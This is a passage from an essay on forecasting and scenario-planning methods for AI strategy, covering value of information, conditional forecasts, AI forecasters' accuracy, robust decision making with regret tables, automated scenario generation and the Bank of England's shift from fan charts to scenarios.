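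Their own example shows that a sign can be uninformative. To find out whether China was on course to be "triumphant" by 2050, they suggested asking whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. It grew by about 5%. Growth above 10% was so unlikely under any scenario that analysts could learn almost nothing from the answer.

Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, of RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, developed the method further in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. They break each scenario into drivers and signals, turn the signals into forecasting questions, keep the most informative ones, and feed the forecasts back into the scenarios when policymakers are due to plan. The team behind this work, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, has since closed. Its archive has the results of 298 scored questions, which measure its forecasters' accuracy but don't show whether any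 official changed a plan.

### Choosing what to ask

A question is most useful if its answer is likely to change someone's mind. Forecasters measure this as the value of information, the amount by which they expect the answer to reduce their uncertainty. The uncertainty about an event with probability p is its entropy in bits,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. If a sign has probability q, and the event's probability would become p₁ if the sign appeared and p₀ if it didn't, the value of information is

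H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀).

The table applies this to the two signs in the official's example and to a rare one, a government takeover of a leading AI laboratory. The assumed chance of a takeover is 2% before a take-off and 0.2% before a slowdown.

| Sign | Chance of seeing it | Chance of take-off if seen | If not seen | Value in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167-hour time horizon | 63% | 57% | 11% | 0.17 |
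| Revenue doubles | 45% | 67% | 18% | 0.18 |
| Laboratory takeover | 0.9% | 87% | 40% | 0.006 |

The takeover would change the official's mind the most, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is nearly worthless. Asking about 10% growth in China had the same problem.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, used this measure to look for good questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking which events before 2100 would substantially change their estimates. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and made conditional forecasts of extinction, one assuming the event happened and one assuming it didn't.

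Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The most informative new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an adequate response, would remove 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the most informative popular question, about success in aligning very capable AI with human intentions.

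These results depend on eight people's quick guesses about how they would react to events decades away, and nobody will know until at least 2030 whether they update as they expected. The procedure was also expensive. In the ranking, the sign that would most persuade superforecasters is a disaster, which is a poor early warning. Experts put more value on signs about AI's capabilities and alignment, which could appear sooner. If a ministry's advisers disagree in this way, a trigger might convince only some of them.

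AI could reduce the work of searching for questions, but it isn't very good at it yet. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to suggest an informative intermediate question for each of 293 prediction markets, then measured how much the market price moved when that question resolved. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 bits. Picking a moment at random scored 0.007, and picking the largest movement with hindsight scored 0.129. Nobody could reach the hindsight score in practice, and stronger models have come out since, but the best model's score was much closer to the random one.

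Small differences in the wording of questions had a large effect on scores. One market was on whether jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model scored 0.135 bits with a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, because the price moved sharply when they made two arrests. Another scored 0.002 bits with a question about whether they would arrest and charge a suspect, because the charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted.

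### If Congress passes the law

Conditional forecasts can also be about decisions, such as whether to pass a law, and Sarma and colleagues want more of this kind. But these forecasts can suggest the opposite of a decision's actual effect. Suppose that legislators are more likely to regulate AI if it starts to behave dangerously, and that their law would cut the risk of a serious accident by a third. Forecasters could still correctly expect a higher risk if the law passes than if it doesn't, because its passage would be a sign that AI had become dangerous.

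| | Chance of this case | Chance that the law passes | Accident risk with the law | Accident risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI behaves dangerously | 20% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| AI doesn't | 80% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

An accurate forecaster would say that the chance of an accident is 14% if the law passes and 4% if it doesn't. The law looks harmful because it passes mostly when AI is already dangerous. To learn its effect, an official would have to compare the risks with and without the law at the same level of existing danger. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because if the law doesn't pass, nobody can check a forecast that assumed it would.

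Alexander (2026) suggests in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters could deal with the first problem. Ten yes-or-no background conditions make 1,024 combinations. No human panel would work through them all, but an AI system could, and the official could then compare cases that differ only in whether the law passes. At least one company is trying something like this, but no study shows how well it works.

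On ordinary questions, AI forecasters now match the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a test comparing AI systems with superforecasters, concluded in July 2026 that the best models had probably caught up (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. In a separate contest that used current human forecasts, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

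AI forecasters make Scoblic and Tetlock's method much more practical. The RAND Forecasting Initiative needed 3,433 people to forecast 409 questions over seven seasons, whereas a planner could now ask an AI forecaster about hundreds of signs and repeat the questions every week.

It is less clear that AI forecasters can handle conditional questions. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the AIs had improved but were still behind top superforecasters, and expected results from a new test within months. The institute is also testing AI forecasters with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's true effect, then compare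 it with the forecasts.

AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress, which is what AI strategists most need from them. Like human forecasters, they have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one. An official who used them to compare the chances of a take-off and a slowdown might therefore give the take-off too little weight.

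### Finding where a plan breaks

Robust decision making tests a plan against many possible futures instead of trying to predict which future is likely. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the approach in a 2003 book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006) describes it as a mixture of narrative scenarios and quantitative methods.

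Analysts start with a plan and a computer model of the system it is meant to manage. They run the plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of uncertain values, then search the results for the conditions under which the plan fails and use these as the scenarios. They revise the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. This method avoids having to choose scenarios at the start, but someone still has to decide which values can vary and by how much.

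In the best-known case, RAND researchers tested a southern Californian water agency's 2005 plan in 450 futures. The plan became too expensive in about 120 of them, mostly when rainfall dropped sharply, imported water became scarcer and less water soaked into the ground. The agency could avoid many of these failures by saving more water early and reviewing the plan as conditions changed.

Analysts often compare plans by regret, the difference between a plan's cost in some future and the cost of the best plan for that future. Suppose a health service can cut training and rely on AI, train as many people as it does now, or train fewer people while introducing AI gradually. The table gives invented costs in billions of pounds, with regret in brackets.

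| Plan | AI slows | Trend continues | Take-off | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on AI | 20 (14) | 4 (0) | 7 (0) | 14 |
| Train as now | 6 (0) | 10 (6) | 12 (5) | 6 |
| Do some of both | 9 (3) | 6 (2) | 8 (1) | 3 |

Relying on AI is the best plan if the trend continues or if there is a take-off. Doing some of both is not the best plan in any of the three futures, but it never costs over £3 billion more than the best plan for that future, so it is the robust choice.

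If a continued trend is twice as likely as a take-off, relying on AI costs less on average than doing some of both when the chance of a slowdown is below about 13%, and more when it is above. The health service therefore needs only good evidence on which side of 13% the chance falls, not an exact forecast. This may be the most useful way to combine the methods, because the analysis of plans shows which probability matters and forecasters can concentrate on it.

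The approach's main weakness for AI is that it depends on a model. A water agency has decades of data on rain and reservoirs, but nobody can simulate how a much more capable AI would change a health service, so the costs would be guesses. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) proposes the approach for national security, where models are also poor. The fishery experiment, in which people who saw scenarios chose robust strategies more often, avoided this problem because the researchers had written the rules of the simulated fishery.

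Leaving out a future can also change which plan is the robust choice. Suppose the first table omitted a future in which a court or a foreign government forces the health service to switch its AI off, and the three plans then cost £30 billion, £6 billion and £14 billion. Adding that future raises the highest regret for doing some of both from £3 billion to £8 billion, while the highest regret for training as now stays at £6 billion, so training as now becomes the robust choice.

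### More combinations than anyone can read

One response is to generate many more futures. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies the largest risks from AI, recommends scenario planning because neither AI experts nor forecasters predict AI well. It sees scenario planning and forecasting as complementary. Most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners can use scenarios to identify which questions they need forecasters to answer.

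It also recommends that planners vary several uncertainties at once, because they interact. Early arrival of very capable AI might be bad if safety is hard to achieve but good if it is easy, and someone who considers only timing would miss this. However, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Three possible dates and three levels of difficulty already make nine scenarios. Convergence Analysis describes one study of AI and European competition law with five factors and 486 combinations, and another study with 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations.

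The researchers who started with 15 million combinations surveyed experts on each factor, then used a computer to find four scenarios that best represented clusters of their answers. This also combines forecasts with scenarios, but it gives up part of what scenarios are for, because a future that few of the experts expected is unlikely to be among the four.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program of the same name that generates scenarios without ranking them by likelihood. An analyst describes the starting situation, the possible events, the conditions each event requires, and what each participant wants. The program then searches for every distinct outcome it can reach within a limited number of events, and returns one story for each outcome that passes tests for consistency, relevance and challenge to the expected future.

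To test it, they modelled relations among six countries as of January 1, 2021, using data from a large news database and a limit of five events. The program returned eight stories, in which five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, all between pairs in that group of five. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2% of the time.

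Random picking is easy to beat, however, because anyone who followed the news could have named the more hostile pairs. Abdelwahed and colleagues also built the model in 2026, when they knew which wars had happened, so hindsight could have influenced the countries they chose and the rules they wrote.

A second test, on shipping, is less impressive. For each of four routes, the program returned three outcomes, such as the route closing, ships diverting around it, or both. The Suez Canal set therefore included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversions from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but outcomes this broad could hardly have excluded them. The set missed the production stops of January 2024. The program can combine events in ways that tired workshop participants might not, but someone has to enter the events first. For AI, an analyst who didn't think of a political stop would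 get a long list of scenarios without one.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

Central banks have more experience than AI planners of publishing forecasts with a range around them. The Bank of England has used fan charts since 1996, which show its central forecast for inflation surrounded by shaded bands that widen with time. The Bank intends the whole shaded area to contain the outcome 90% of the time. In May 2021 it expected inflation to peak at about 2.5% at the end of that year, but inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022.

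The Bank then asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In his report, published in April 2024, he found that its forecasts had become much less accurate, though not noticeably worse than those of other central banks. He thought the Bank's process emphasized the central forecast too much. Staff tended to adjust the previous forecast a little at a time, which could make them slow to notice that the economy had changed. This resembles the anchoring that critics of AI charts worry about, though the Bank has far more data than AI forecasters do.

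Bernanke recommended dropping the fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't explain more directly, and drew little public attention. He wanted the Bank to keep a central forecast but publish selected scenarios beside it, which would show what might go wrong and how policymakers would respond. A scenario in which energy prices jump, for example, could show readers in advance whether the Bank would be likely to raise interest rates. A fan chart can't show this, because each point in its bands could result from many causes.

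The Bank committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations. Later in 2024 its rate-setting committee began to describe three cases for how quickly inflationary pressure would fade. In May 2025 it published two numerical scenarios, one in which weak demand lowered inflation and one in which wage and price rises proved more persistent. It was slower to drop the fan charts, which were still in its reports in early 2025.

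The change makes the committee's reasoning easier to follow, but it is too early to say whether it has improved decisions. No similar bank without scenarios offers a clean comparison. The two scenarios of May 2025 were also fairly mild. Neither involved a new shock on the scale of 2022, so readers learned little about how the Bank would handle another. The committee also has to choose a single interest rate, and members who accept the same scenarios can weight them differently. Since November 2025, the minutes have included a statement from each member, so outsiders can see which risks each had in mind.
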